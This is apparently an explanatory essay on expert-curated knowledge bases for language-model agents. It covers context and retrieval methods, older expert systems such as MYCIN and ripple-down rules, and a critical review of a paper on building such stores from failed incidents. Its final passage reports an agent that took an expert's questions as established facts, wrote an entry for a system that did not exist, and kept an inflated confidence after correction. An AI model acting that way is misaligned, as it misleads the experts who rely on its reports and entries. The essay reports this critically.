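# Expert-curated knowledge bases for language-model agents, and what human correction changes

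## What a curated knowledge base is and how an agent reads it

A curated knowledge base is a lasting store of facts that human experts have written or checked and that a language-model agent reads while it works. It may be one text file of house rules, a few hundred linked pages, or thousands of searchable support articles. Each record is called an entry. Organisations build these stores because even a strong general model lacks most of what their own staff know. When the agent gets something wrong, a specialist can reject the answer and change the store, and the agent then tries again using the new text.

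A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. An agent is a language model connected to ordinary software called a harness. The harness gives the model a task, lets it call tools that search a database, open a file or run code, and returns the results to the model until it gives a final answer.

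The model can draw on parametric memory, the knowledge that training left in its weights, and on context, all the text it can see when it produces an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains this distinction in its lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what the context includes: standing instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, documents, tool definitions, and the answer as the model writes it. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The software resends the whole context on every turn, which costs money each time.

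### What training leaves out

Language models are trained mostly on published text. *TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026), a benchmark of work on corporate software, gives an example of what never gets published: two modules that look independent share data through a nightly batch job, and the last change to that job broke the finance reconciliation. A model can't work out facts like these by reasoning.

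Some of the missing knowledge is in private documents, which an agent can search once the company gives it access. But *KnowPilot* (Xi, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for specialist writing, argues that much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts use it daily but have never written it down. An expert has to express this knowledge before an agent can use it, and often does so while correcting a draft.

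### One entry in full

Many large companies keep their accounts and stock records in software from SAP. SAP's older product, ECC, recorded each movement of goods in two database tables, MKPF for the document's header and MSEG for its lines. The newer product, S/4HANA, uses a single table, MATDOC. Companies that convert from ECC to S/4HANA bring years of their own programs, written in SAP's language ABAP, and some still write to the old tables. The knowledge base that Sriram and colleagues tested has an entry for this case, given here in simpler wording.

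| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | MKPF and MSEG, the material-document tables, after an S/4HANA conversion |
| Applies when | Custom ABAP code writes directly to the tables, or reads total stock from tables such as MARD |
| Knowledge | The data now live in MATDOC. MKPF and MSEG survive as compatibility views. The system redirects reads and does not redirect writes, so a direct INSERT into MSEG can vanish without an error |
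| Migration | Replace direct writes with SAP's released interface for goods movements (GOODSMVT_CREATE), and read stock through the new access classes |
| Source | SAP Notes 2206980 and 2267140 |

gabriel_kunz, a product expert on SAP's community site, explains why the reads still work. SAP wanted its customers' existing programs to keep running after the change, so the database layer sends a query on an old table such as MARD to a view that calculates the figures from the new data. According to the entry, no similar mechanism redirects writes.

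A model that reviews such a routine without the entry can explain the code correctly and still miss that its INSERT now does nothing, because nothing in the routine shows this. Sriram and colleagues report that the same model, with the relevant SAP Notes in its context, flagged the silent data loss, cited the note and proposed the fix. The routine is private, but SAP documents the INSERT's behavior for its customers. Without the notes, the model failed to apply that fact to the routine. Other entries are entirely private, such as a table that maps one firm's field names in one system to those in another.

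### Putting the whole store in the context

The simplest way to give an agent a knowledge base is to load all of it every time. Coding agents do this with instruction files. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a file, CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. The agent can also read AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use. The documentation advises keeping each file under 200 lines, because longer files take up more context and the model follows them less reliably. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either one. Software should enforce any rule that must always hold.

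If an agent loads the whole knowledge base on every turn, no entry is left out, but the agent also has to read the irrelevant ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this at Workday, a maker of personnel and finance software, in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*. They hid a unique code in each of a set of instruction files and asked small open models for the code in the relevant file. With five files loaded in full, Qwen3-14B used 1,652 tokens per task and always succeeded. With fifty, it used 14,875 tokens and succeeded 13% of the time. With a hundred, the text exceeded the model's 32,000-token window and every run crashed. When the model saw only an index first and then opened one file, it used 2,719 tokens with fifty files and succeeded 72% of the time. These models are far weaker than today's leading ones, and the results are inconsistent (at twenty files, the smaller Qwen3-8B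 succeeded 38% of the time with the index and 68% without it), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Current models with very large context windows may still have this problem. Anthropic warns of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the token count grows, but measurements are less clear. On *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over long descriptions of networks, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44% from 200,000 tokens to 922,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant.

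*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes most of the loss to rival passages that resemble the one the model needs, and comparatively little to length. That would be a problem for a curated knowledge base, whose entries all concern one domain and often sound alike. The same paper cites experiments in which earlier values of a fact disrupted recall of the latest one, and accuracy fell towards zero as updates accumulated. A corrected entry should therefore replace the old one, since keeping both makes the error the expert meant to fix more likely.

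### Retrieving matching passages

Retrieval gives the model only a selection from the store. Software cuts the store into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It does the same with the question, then pastes the passages with the closest embeddings into the context. The software can also pick passages by keyword search, or combine the two methods. The selection is small, with five results from the private store in KnowPilot and 25 passages in TILES. The model then answers in a single step, which is cheap. Sun, Wei and Hsieh (2026), in *Corpus2Skill*, paid $0.007 a question for this on a customer-support test.

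The typical failure is that the search misses the right passage and the model cannot see what was left out. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, describes the model as confined to a fixed set of candidates chosen by the search engine. Company documents may be especially hard to search. On *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), embedding search led to correct answers on only 32.8% of the "semantic" questions and found 24.8% of the relevant material, even though the benchmark's designers had limited the wording those questions shared with the documents in order to favour it.

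This is how the agent in TILES missed the notes behind the MSEG entry. The agent searches one package and one topic of the store at a time, and at first the software sent the MSEG task to the wrong package. Sriram and colleagues corrected the routing, but the score stayed at about 6% because the agent's search ranked a general finance document, filed under the same topic, above the notes it needed. When they moved the notes to a separate topic, the score rose to about 72%. A reviewer looking only at the wrong answer might well have rewritten the notes, which would have had no effect because they were already correct.

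Retrieval also passes on any faults in the knowledge base. Xi and colleagues caution that outdated or inaccurate documents can make the output worse than it would be with no documents.

An agent that can search several times, reword its query and open whole documents avoids part of the problem. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, switching from a single search to this kind of tool use mattered more than any other design choice.

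### Navigating through an index

In navigation, the agent starts with a short index and opens what it needs. The common format is the skill, which Agent Skills' *What are skills* defines as a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions. The folder can also include scripts and reference material. A skill loads in stages, and Anthropic's *Why use Skills* gives a token count for each. Names and descriptions, about 100 tokens per skill, are in the context from the start. The instructions, under 5,000 tokens, load only when the model judges the skill relevant. Other files use no tokens until the agent opens them. For example, if a user wants a summary of a PDF, the agent matches the request to the description of a PDF skill and opens its instructions. These refer to a separate guide on filling in forms, which the agent doesn't open because the task involves no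 forms.

Sun and colleagues used the same format for facts. A model sorted 6,221 support articles from the website builder Wix into six top-level topics and wrote 665 small navigation files. The answering agent moved from topic to subtopic to article, backing out of branches that led nowhere. Its answers scored 0.767 for factual accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.537 for plain embedding search, but cost $0.153 each, about 22 times as much as with embedding search. RAPTOR, which searches a tree of machine-written summaries without letting the agent browse it, scored 0.704 at $0.012 per answer, giving nearly three quarters of the improvement over embedding search for under a tenth of the price. Across eleven document collections, navigation beat the best alternative on five, tied on three and lost on three. It did badly on material with no natural topics, such as pools of general-knowledge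 questions or stacks of similar tables.

An agent can use both file commands and embedding search. On *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark built on a large document collection, agents limited to plain embedding search scored 27% lower in relative terms than agents using ordinary file commands. Agents with both did best for two of the three models tested, and the combination cost 6–13% less than file commands alone for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

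An agent navigating a knowledge base can fail by never opening the file it needs. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gave agents 82 tasks along with the skills each task needed, then added irrelevant skills to the library. With none added, agents opened 73.6% of the skills they needed. With 1,000 added, they opened 27.4%, and in about half of all runs they opened nothing. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full list, without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the right ones. So the models could recognise the right skills but often overlooked them while doing the task. On a ten-task subset, blanking out the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and locations without shortening the list reversed most of the loss, which again points to competing text more than to length. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern in libraries of up to thirty skills,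 where most failures were runs in which the agent opened no skill, and few came from opening the wrong one.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues had a separate step choose up to five skills before the work starts. This helped, but the agent can't use any skill that step left out, even if it needs the skill later in the task.

Their results show that an agent's performance can be a misleading measure of its knowledge base. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 30.9% of the skills it needed, down from 81.3%, but its success rate on the tasks fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. Strong models often find the answer another way, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent read the entry.

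### Who writes the entries, and what is in them

Experts write some entries themselves, as the SAP practitioners did for part of the store in TILES. In other cases, a model drafts the entries and a person reviews them. For example, Claude Code's /init command examines a project and generates a first CLAUDE.md for the developer to refine. Other notes can take effect without human review. In what Anthropic calls auto memory, Claude decides what to save from a session, including the user's corrections, and reads the notes back in later sessions. Users can open and edit these notes but don't have to. Only text that an expert has written or checked counts as curated, and "checked" can mean anything from a line-by-line review to a quick approval.

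One store can mix these origins. In the Wix test, people wrote the articles and a model wrote the index used to find them, so a fault in the index would hide even a good article.

The content includes facts about a domain, such as "MSEG is now a view", and procedures for a task, such as "For every write to the database, look up the table before approving the code". For Claude Code, Anthropic advises keeping facts that matter in every session in CLAUDE.md, and suggests creating a skill when part of that file has grown into a procedure. Facts and procedures are not always kept separate. Skills can also hold reference material, and the MSEG entry has a "knowledge" field followed by a "migration" field with instructions for handling the change. Meta keeps the two in separate files in its agent for compliance reviews, so that after a failure its staff can check which of the two was wrong.

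### Editing text instead of retraining

An organisation could try to put its facts into the model by training it further on its own material. That changes the model's weights, but nobody can find the fact about MSEG in the weights, check it against its source, or remove it when SAP changes the software. A knowledge-base entry is ordinary text, so an expert can read it in under a minute, compare it with the previous version and undo a change. The next agent to read the entry gets the new wording. The organisation can also keep the entry when it changes models. In TILES, five different models were given the same store.

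A curated knowledge base has weaknesses that knowledge trained into the model does not. An entry uses tokens each time the agent reads it and has no effect when the agent doesn't. More importantly for judging what correction achieves, editing the knowledge base does not change the model, so the old mistake can return if the entry is deleted.

A reviewer can make a correction in several places. Suppose the reviewer rejects the agent's verdict that the INSERT into MSEG is harmless. Explaining the problem in the chat fixes this answer, but the explanation may be lost when the session ends or when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. The reviewer can instead add or amend an entry so that later sessions have the fact. Anthropic recommends adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. If the entry already existed and the agent never looked for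 it, changing the review procedure makes more sense. The reviewer can also save the routine and the right verdict as a test. The test won't improve any answers by itself, but it will show if a later edit brings the mistake back.

Evidence on such stores needs to cover accuracy, calibration and transfer. For accuracy, the question is whether an agent with the store gets more right than the same model without it, and how much of any gain comes from the experts' curation rather than from having the company's documents. Calibration is the match between how confident an agent says it is and how often it is right. Supplied text could make an agent surer of its answers without making them any better. Transfer is improvement on tasks other than the ones that were corrected. For example, a test could check whether, after the correction about MSEG, the agent catches a write to another table that SAP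 has replaced or can only repeat what the entry says about MSEG.

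## What earlier expert systems showed about correction by specialists

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, programs that used knowledge taken from specialists. The knowledge base held if-then rules about one field, such as bacterial infections, and a separate program, the inference engine, applied them to the facts of a case. Most specialists couldn't program, so a "knowledge engineer" interviewed them and wrote the rules. Davis (1979) wrote in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that assembling a knowledge base by hand could take several person-years.

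Much of the difficulty in building expert systems lay in interviewing the experts. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" in which experts were unavailable, unwilling, or unable to put into words everything relevant that they knew. They were much better at spotting mistakes. In an example from the course notes *Interaction with Expert*, a diagnostic program ranked lung cancer first for a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever and heart symptoms. She had endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. The physician agreed that lung cancer fitted the symptoms but would never have expected it in someone so young. The program's builders then added rules that used a patient's age to rule out certain cancers.

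### Repairing MYCIN after a wrong answer

MYCIN, a Stanford University program, advised physicians on antibiotics. Davis built a companion program, TEIRESIAS, so that a physician could correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. The published example, from December 1975, shows the whole correction loop.

MYCIN named two likely causes of a patient's bloodstream infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* didn't belong there and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus*, were missing. TEIRESIAS had a full record of the rules MYCIN had applied, so it could display the one that led to *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184. This rule gave weak support to *Pseudomonas* when a bacterium looked a certain way and its broader category was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but said that the category should have been known to be Enterobacteriaceae,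 a large family that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that might have reached that category, each with the condition that had failed. The expert approved both, which meant that a rule was missing.

By this point the expert had a very narrow question to answer. Davis contrasts asking an expert "What should I know about the patient?" with showing a mistake, the facts of the case and the program's reasoning, then asking what the expert knows that the program lacks. The expert typed a new rule, number 383, in English: if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS misread the wording, and the expert corrected it. After comparing the draft with similar rules, TEIRESIAS proposed one more condition, that the organism had entered through the gut.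 The expert agreed and typed a reason for the change, and TEIRESIAS reran the case. *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the results and both missing bacteria appeared, because an existing rule that named them could apply only after the program had concluded Enterobacteriaceae.

The demonstration took place under favourable conditions. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so adding a single rule was bound to repair it, and the log gives the expert's name as "Dr. Davis". TEIRESIAS reran only the case that had prompted the change, and Davis says the work had considered the effect of a new rule on the rest of the knowledge base "only briefly". TEIRESIAS had also copied the condition about the gut from this patient's record, which guaranteed that the rule would work for this patient, but Davis noted that the right condition might be more general. The session shows that an expert could find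 and fill a gap, but not whether MYCIN got better at diagnosing other patients.

TEIRESIAS prompted experts for the reason behind a rule because MYCIN's experts had sometimes looked "in astonishment" at an old rule that seemed to make little sense. The program stored the reason with the author's name, the date and the case.

A failure could also lead to a repair without an expert writing the new rule. *Refining the Knowledge Base of a Diagnostic Expert System* (Pazzani, 1986) describes a program that diagnosed faults in the attitude control of a satellite, the DSCS-III. When the program failed, it refined its heuristics, the rules that link odd behaviour to a likely fault. It derived them from a device model, a description of what each part does and how the parts connect (Pazzani, 1987, *Failure-Driven Learning of Fault Diagnosis Heuristics*). Engineers could write this description with less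 effort than it took to encode and debug an expert's heuristics. After learning, the system did as well as it had with a domain expert's rules, and sometimes better. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) proposed a middle course in which the user reports the failure and the program tries to explain it, perhaps by questioning the user. Pazzani's result is encouraging for satellites, which have wiring diagrams, but nobody has a comparable model of why a finance department schedules its reconciliation as it does.

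### How ripple-down rules contain a correction

Adding one rule to a large rule base could change conclusions elsewhere, because rules depended on one another's results. The Garvan Institute in Sydney had this problem with GARVAN-ES1, which added comments on thyroid tests to laboratory reports for general practitioners. The system entered routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by Gaines and Compton, reports that it grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and became hard to maintain.

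Paul Compton and Bob Jansen, who developed ripple-down rules in response, had noticed that when experts were asked how they reached a conclusion, they justified it rather than describing their reasoning. The justification depended on the case in front of them, so a new rule should apply only in the situation that prompted it.

When an expert rejects the system's conclusion, the software finds the rule responsible and its "cornerstone case", the past case that led someone to write that rule. The expert supplies the right conclusion and picks at least one feature that the new case has and the old one lacks. That feature becomes the condition of a new rule, which the software attaches to the old rule as an exception. The software tests the exception only when the old rule applies.

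Gaines and Compton give a real example from the thyroid rules, with numbers in place of diagnosis names. One rule gives diagnosis 32 if T3, a thyroid hormone, and FTI, an index of another thyroid hormone, are both low. An exception to that rule, prompted by case 25, gives diagnosis 11 if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. Case 41 later met the same conditions and got diagnosis 11, but the correct diagnosis was 15.

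| Feature | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | low | low |
| FTI | low | low |
| TSH | high | high |
| Sick | no | yes |
| Ovulatory | yes | no |
| Borderline TSH field | missing | high |
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 15 |

Three features separate the two patients. The expert chose one of them, "sick", and the software added an exception to the exception: if the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15. Case 25 still gets diagnosis 11, and a patient with normal T3 never reaches either exception. The expert could have made the rule narrower by requiring all three differences.

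"Not ovulatory" would also have passed the check against the stored case, since it separates the two patients too. The check keeps the old answer from changing, but it doesn't test whether the expert's reason is medically sound or a coincidence, so whether the rule works for the next patient depends on the expert's choice.

Later versions allow several conclusions for one case, such as a diagnosis and a recommendation for a further test. A new rule can then affect many stored cases, and the expert has to keep adding conditions until the rule excludes every stored case it would wrongly change. Compton, Preston and colleagues report in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that experts usually produced a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases. They also say that this is "not total validation". The process preserves earlier performance on the cornerstone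 cases, but a mistake on a case that nobody stored can go unnoticed.

### The record in medical laboratories

When Compton and Jansen rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules, the new version needed about 550 rules, which were simpler than the original 650. The rate of adding rules rose from about two a day to ten an hour. Part of the increase may have come from doing the job a second time, with the diagnoses already settled.

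PEIRS was a better test, because a doctor built most of it while the laboratory was using it. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, gives its history. PEIRS ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A doctor training in chemical pathology wrote about 2,000 rules, only about 200 of them before the system went live. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and about 100 of them carried comments, which a pathologist checked. PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send cases to it.

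Some of the people behind PEIRS then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, now Beamtree, whose customers have built more than 800 knowledge bases, the largest with about 16,000 rules. A pathologist typically takes a minute or two to add a rule, and Richards reports that the time doesn't grow with the size of the knowledge base. Most of these figures come from the company and from Compton, who owns a small share of it. But the company also logged what its users did, and *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) used those logs to show that experts kept adding knowledge for years.

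*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* follows one knowledge base over eight years, and correcting it took less time as it aged. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, though they never stopped adding them. The total is at most about 100 hours for 3,000 rules, or two minutes a rule, which agrees with the typical time.

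The fall in hours could mean that errors became rarer or that fewer people were checking for them. These laboratories let the software release many reports without a manual check. Of the 7.5 million reports that Beamtree (2023) counted from 12 laboratories between April and September 2011, 85.4% went out this way. At Clinipath, a laboratory in Perth, the share was between 70% and 95% in several areas of testing, according to the trade magazine CAP Today, and Clinipath's chief executive expected it to rise "as we become more confident in the interpretation". The release rate therefore reflects trust in the software as well as the quality of its reports, and pathologists can't reject reports they don't see. The software does hold back patterns it doesn't recognise, so the errors most likely to be missed are wrong comments on cases that look familiar.

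There is less evidence about errors themselves. The company says that one large laboratory cut errors in incoming test requests by 73%, but that figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the comments the laboratory sends out.

Compton and colleagues tried to make a system flag its own likely errors. Their software gave a warning whenever a case had a value outside the range already seen for the same sequence of rules. In an earlier trial, in which people rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand, the warnings caught every error but were unnecessary in some 40% of cases, so a laboratory would still have to check a large share of its output. In a larger study with simulated experts, the warnings caught many errors but not all.

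One useful comparison on transfer comes from IBM researchers, who cleaned up Indian street addresses with a commercial tool, two machine-learning methods and ripple-down rules. All four did about equally well on addresses from the region that had supplied the training data. On addresses from all over India, the ripple-down rules did much better than the others, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like. The researchers had also written some rules in advance and maintained dictionaries of terms, so the advantage can't be attributed entirely to the corrections, but knowledge that people entered for one region did help in others.

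### Which lessons apply to language-model agents

Starting from a concrete failure still makes sense, and Demand-Driven Context, a recent method for language-model agents, takes this approach. The expert no longer has to guess what the agent might need, and the failed case can serve as a test. Keeping the reason with the change is just as useful for a text entry as it was for rule 383, since somebody will eventually want to delete the entry.

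If a patient meets a rule's conditions, an expert system's inference engine applies the rule exactly as written. A language model doesn't guarantee this, because it may never open the entry, as often happened in the tests by Liu and colleagues, or may misread it. Correcting an entry changes what the agent can read, but the expert still has to check whether the agent's answer changes.

Tracing the fault is also harder with an agent. TEIRESIAS could display the rule that produced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. An agent's log can show which files the agent opened, but not which sentence, if any, determined its answer.

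A new text entry can also affect unrelated questions by pushing a better entry down the search results, whereas a ripple-down exception can change only the cases that an earlier rule used to handle. In the purer ripple-down systems, nobody deletes or changes a rule, because the software always gives the exception priority. A corrected text entry has no such priority, which is one more reason for it to replace the old one.

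Stored cases are still useful, and modern regression tests for agents serve the same purpose. Rerunning a case once is enough to check a system with fixed rules, which always gives the same answer to the same case, but not a language model, which can pass once and fail the next time.

Putting rules around a newer system can restore some of the certainty of older expert systems. *Paul Compton's home page* describes projects in which another program's conclusion stands unless a ripple-down rule overrides it. In one project, the rules corrected a machine-learning model for credit risk that had been trained on too few examples of some kinds of case. This approach suits decisions with well-defined input fields and a short list of possible answers, but it is much less suited to an agent that writes a migration plan.

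Rigid rules have a drawback too. The thyroid rule for sick patients checks only one field, so it misses a patient whose illness is recorded only in a doctor's note. A language model given the same rule as a sentence might apply it to that patient, but it might also apply it to someone the rule doesn't fit.

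## A case record of nine incidents and one diagnosis rejected twice

TEIRESIAS and ripple-down rules both started from a wrong answer and worked back to the missing rule. Navakoti and Navakoti (2026) take a similar approach with language-model agents in *Demand-Driven Context*, a preprint from March. Raj Navakoti is a software engineer at IKEA. The paper, which traces the idea to Pazzani's satellite program, describes a method for building a curated knowledge base from an agent's failed attempts at real problems. It then follows an agent through nine computer incidents at an invented retailer. For one incident, it records each answer the expert rejected, the expert's comments and what the agent did next.

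Agents can already learn from failure without human help. Reflexion has an agent write reflections on a failed task and keep them for the next try, and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) maintains a growing playbook of advice in the agent's context. Navakoti and Navakoti cite a gain of 10.6% for ACE on agent benchmarks. They argue that such methods improve how an agent works but can't supply a fact that nobody has written down. In their example, a payment service keeps two ledgers because regulators began requiring separate audit trails for domestic and international payments in 2019.

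### From a failed attempt to an entry

One round of the method, which the paper calls a cycle, has nine steps.

1. A real problem arrives, such as an incident report or a question from a vendor.
2. Someone sets up a sandbox, a separate workspace that keeps half-finished notes out of the knowledge base.
3. The agent attempts the problem with the entries it has so far. In the first cycle it has none.
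4. The agent lists the information it lacks, sorted into terms, systems, reference data and business logic.
5. An expert answers the items on the list and leaves out whatever this problem doesn't need.
6. The agent tries again with the answers in its context.
7. The expert accepts or rejects the new answer.
8. Once the expert has accepted an answer, the new facts move from the sandbox into the knowledge base as entries.
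9. Someone logs the cycle, from the first attempt to the expert's review notes.

The list from step 4 gives the expert narrow questions, as TEIRESIAS did. In the paper's prose, the agent responds to a rejection by returning to step 4 and listing what it still lacks, but in the pseudocode, the expert supplies a correction straight away and the agent retries. The pseudocode also shows that every retry uses the knowledge base plus the draft entries from the current cycle. Such drafts caused trouble in the sixth incident.

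An entry is a small text file with a header followed by some prose. The header gives the entry's type, identifier, one-line description, status and links to other entries. The paper defines ten entry types, among them software systems, business processes, business terms, technical terms, teams and past decisions. The links also have types, which record, for example, that one system depends on another or implements a business capability. An agent that starts from a failing system can follow these links to whatever else the failure affects. *CLAUDE.md*, the instruction file in the project's repository, directs agents to navigate the entries rather than use retrieval. They choose a folder according to the kind of question, read the entries there, then follow the links in their headers.

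Navakoti and Navakoti's example is an invented order-fulfilment operation that takes online and in-store orders through stock allocation, warehouse picking, carrier routing and delivery in several countries. The agent does the job of an on-call engineer. It reads an incident report, finds the fault that caused the failure (root cause analysis), names the affected systems and recommends a repair. They name neither the model nor the person who played the expert. Since the incidents are synthetic, that person presumably knew the cause of each one from the start.

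In the first incident, thousands of customers had booked a delivery or installation, but their service orders had sat in the status "Ready to Assign" for over a day. The agent couldn't name any of the systems involved. It asked which systems handle service orders, what the status means and how an order moves from one stage to the next. The expert explained that a program called the Service Order Manager hands orders to the Provided Services Manager, which assigns them to an outside routing provider through a message broker. The broker holds messages in queues until another program collects them. "Ready to Assign" covers orders that have passed validation and are waiting for dispatch. The expert's explanation became eight entries. The agent's next diagnosis was that a deployment had connected an unrelated program, AttachmentService, to the queue, where it was taking some of the messages. The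 agent's stated confidence rose from 1 out of 5 to 4.

The agent's first answer was better than its confidence suggested. According to the paper's appendix, before the agent had any entries, it proposed that a deployment might have changed a queue's settings so that the wrong service was collecting the messages. This was very close to the accepted diagnosis, although the incident report had given a hint by mentioning a routine deployment. The entries let the agent name the systems and propose specific safeguards, but the central idea came from its general knowledge of software.

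The accepted answer also contains facts that no model could infer, such as the name AttachmentService and a history of similar outages going back more than two years. Neither fact is in the appendix's excerpt of the expert's answers, so both must have come from the rest of those answers or from documents in the sandbox. Either way, the agent was repeating them, so the case doesn't show how much of the diagnosis it worked out itself.

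### Forty-six entries in 270 minutes

The table gives the authors' counts for all nine cycles. The reuse ratio is *r*/(*e* + *r*), where *e* is the number of new entries and *r* is the number of older entries the agent reused.

| Cycle | Incident | New | Updated | Reused | Reuse ratio | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service orders stuck in a queue | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | Orders not reaching the carrier | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.43 | 25 |
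| 3 | Wrong prices from package weights | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.56 | 30 |
| 4 | Orders missing after a handoff | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0.62 | 30 |
| 5 | In-store orders failing | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0.54 | 30 |
| 6 | Deployment in the wrong region | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0.46 | 45 |
| 7 | Delivery page down at checkout | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0.27 | 30 |
| 8 | Warehouse picking instructions missing | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 9 | Regional booking outage | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.75 | 25 |

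The nine cycles took 270 minutes and produced 46 entries, at just under six minutes each, and 19 updates to older entries. That is slower than the minute or two a pathologist needs to write a ripple-down rule, though an entry holds more than a rule does. It is still quick, partly because an expert on an invented company never has to check whether a system still works as it did last year, or find the colleague who knows.

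The method is harder to use in real companies. In the conference workshop *Build Your First Demand-Driven Context Base*, Navakoti (2026) recalled trying it on a whole business domain and finding that no one person knew enough to fill the gaps, so five or six people would have had to sit down together. The work went faster with one small team's tickets, incidents and documents. Even so, after about 15 cycles by hand, Navakoti called the process "super painful" because engineers in the middle of an incident don't want to answer an agent's questions.

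Of the 46 entries, 12 describe systems, 12 explain technical terms, 9 explain business terms, 5 describe processes and 4 describe business capabilities. The other four cover a platform, a type of user, a data structure and a software interface. None records a decision, although the paper's example of what only people know was the reason behind an old decision about the two ledgers.

### Whether later incidents needed fewer new entries

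Navakoti and Navakoti propose a "convergence hypothesis" with three parts. The number of new entries in cycle *n* should fall in proportion to *n*^(−α) for some positive α. The reuse ratio should rise with every cycle. After 20 to 30 cycles, most new problems within the agent's role should need almost no new entries. If that held, and each cycle still took half an hour, an organisation could equip an agent for a job with 10 to 15 hours of an expert's time.

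The reuse ratio climbed to 0.62 in cycle 4, fell in each of the next three cycles to 0.27, then jumped to 0.75. New entries dropped from 8 to 4 after the first incident, as expected for a store that began empty. They stayed at 4 for another cycle, then rose by one each cycle to reach 8 in cycle 7. The paper calls cycle 7 an outlier because it involved the checkout page and its delivery options, a part of the business that the earlier incidents hadn't touched, but the number of new entries had already been rising for three cycles.

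A power law fitted to the nine counts, using a straight line through their logarithms, has an α of about 0.32 and explains only about 19% of the variation. It still predicts two or three new entries for the 25th incident. For the count to fall from 8 to less than half an entry by then, α would have to be about 0.86, but a curve that steep would give about 26 entries over the first nine incidents, compared with the actual total of 46.

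So the case for convergence rests on the last two incidents, which needed two new entries each, and it depends heavily on the order of the incidents. If the checkout outage had come ninth instead of seventh, the record would have ended on its joint-highest count of new entries.

The amount of reuse didn't keep growing either. It peaked in cycle 4, when the agent reused 8 of the 16 entries then in the store. In cycle 9 it reused 6 of 44. The ratio reached 0.75 because there were few new entries, and the number of new entries depends partly on how the curator divides up the material. One person might write a single long entry where another would write three short ones. The paper acknowledges that different people may also curate different entries for the same problem. It calls the trend suggestive but not statistically significant, which is fair, and says that data collection is under way at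 a real company over more than 20 cycles.

The eight-year laboratory record suggests a more modest expectation, because its experts never stopped adding rules. Laboratories introduce new tests and retailers replace their systems, so some need for new entries should continue no matter how complete the knowledge base once was.

The authors also see progress in the rejections, because the expert rejected at least one answer in four of the first six cycles and in none of the last three. There are 126 ways to pick four cycles out of nine, and 15 of them include none of the last three, so this pattern would occur by chance about 12% of the time. That figure is generous to the authors' claim, because they could have chosen the split between the first six and last three cycles after seeing the results.

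They credit the clean finish to the accumulated knowledge base, but cycle 7 makes that hard to believe. The knowledge base had so little on checkout that the agent reused three entries, updated none and needed eight new ones, yet the expert accepted its first diagnosis. The agent's success there came mostly from the expert's answers about that incident. Perhaps the expert had learned what sort of answer the agent needed, or the later incidents were easier, but the record contains no evidence that distinguishes these explanations.

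### Cycle 6, attempt by attempt

In the sixth incident, customers in Europe saw their orders go straight to "backordered", the status for out-of-stock goods, even though the warehouses had the goods. The knowledge store held 27 entries by then, but none about stock levels or what "backordered" meant. The appendix has the fuller account.

Using only the store, the agent guessed that the Service Order Manager, or some system it queries, was returning wrong stock data for Europe. The guess was vague but correct, and the agent rated its confidence at 1 out of 5.

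The first answer the expert reviewed was more specific, blaming the table that matches each market to its distribution points, the warehouses that serve it. If the table was wrong, the software that decides what the company can promise a customer would be checking the wrong warehouses. The agent's confidence had risen to 3. The expert rejected the answer and said the agent was looking at the wrong layer of the system, because the availability logic was working. The expert added that the agent had acquired "vocabulary without insight" and that its confidence should still be 1.5, and asked it some diagnostic questions.

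The agent took those questions for confirmed facts. On its second attempt, it wrote a detailed history of the incident that gave a misconfigured data-capture process as the established cause, and it created an entry describing a data replication pipeline that the retailer did not have. It had also mistaken warehouse codes such as DP074 for the name of a replication technology. It again gave its confidence as 3, although the expert had just told it that this was too high for the information it had.

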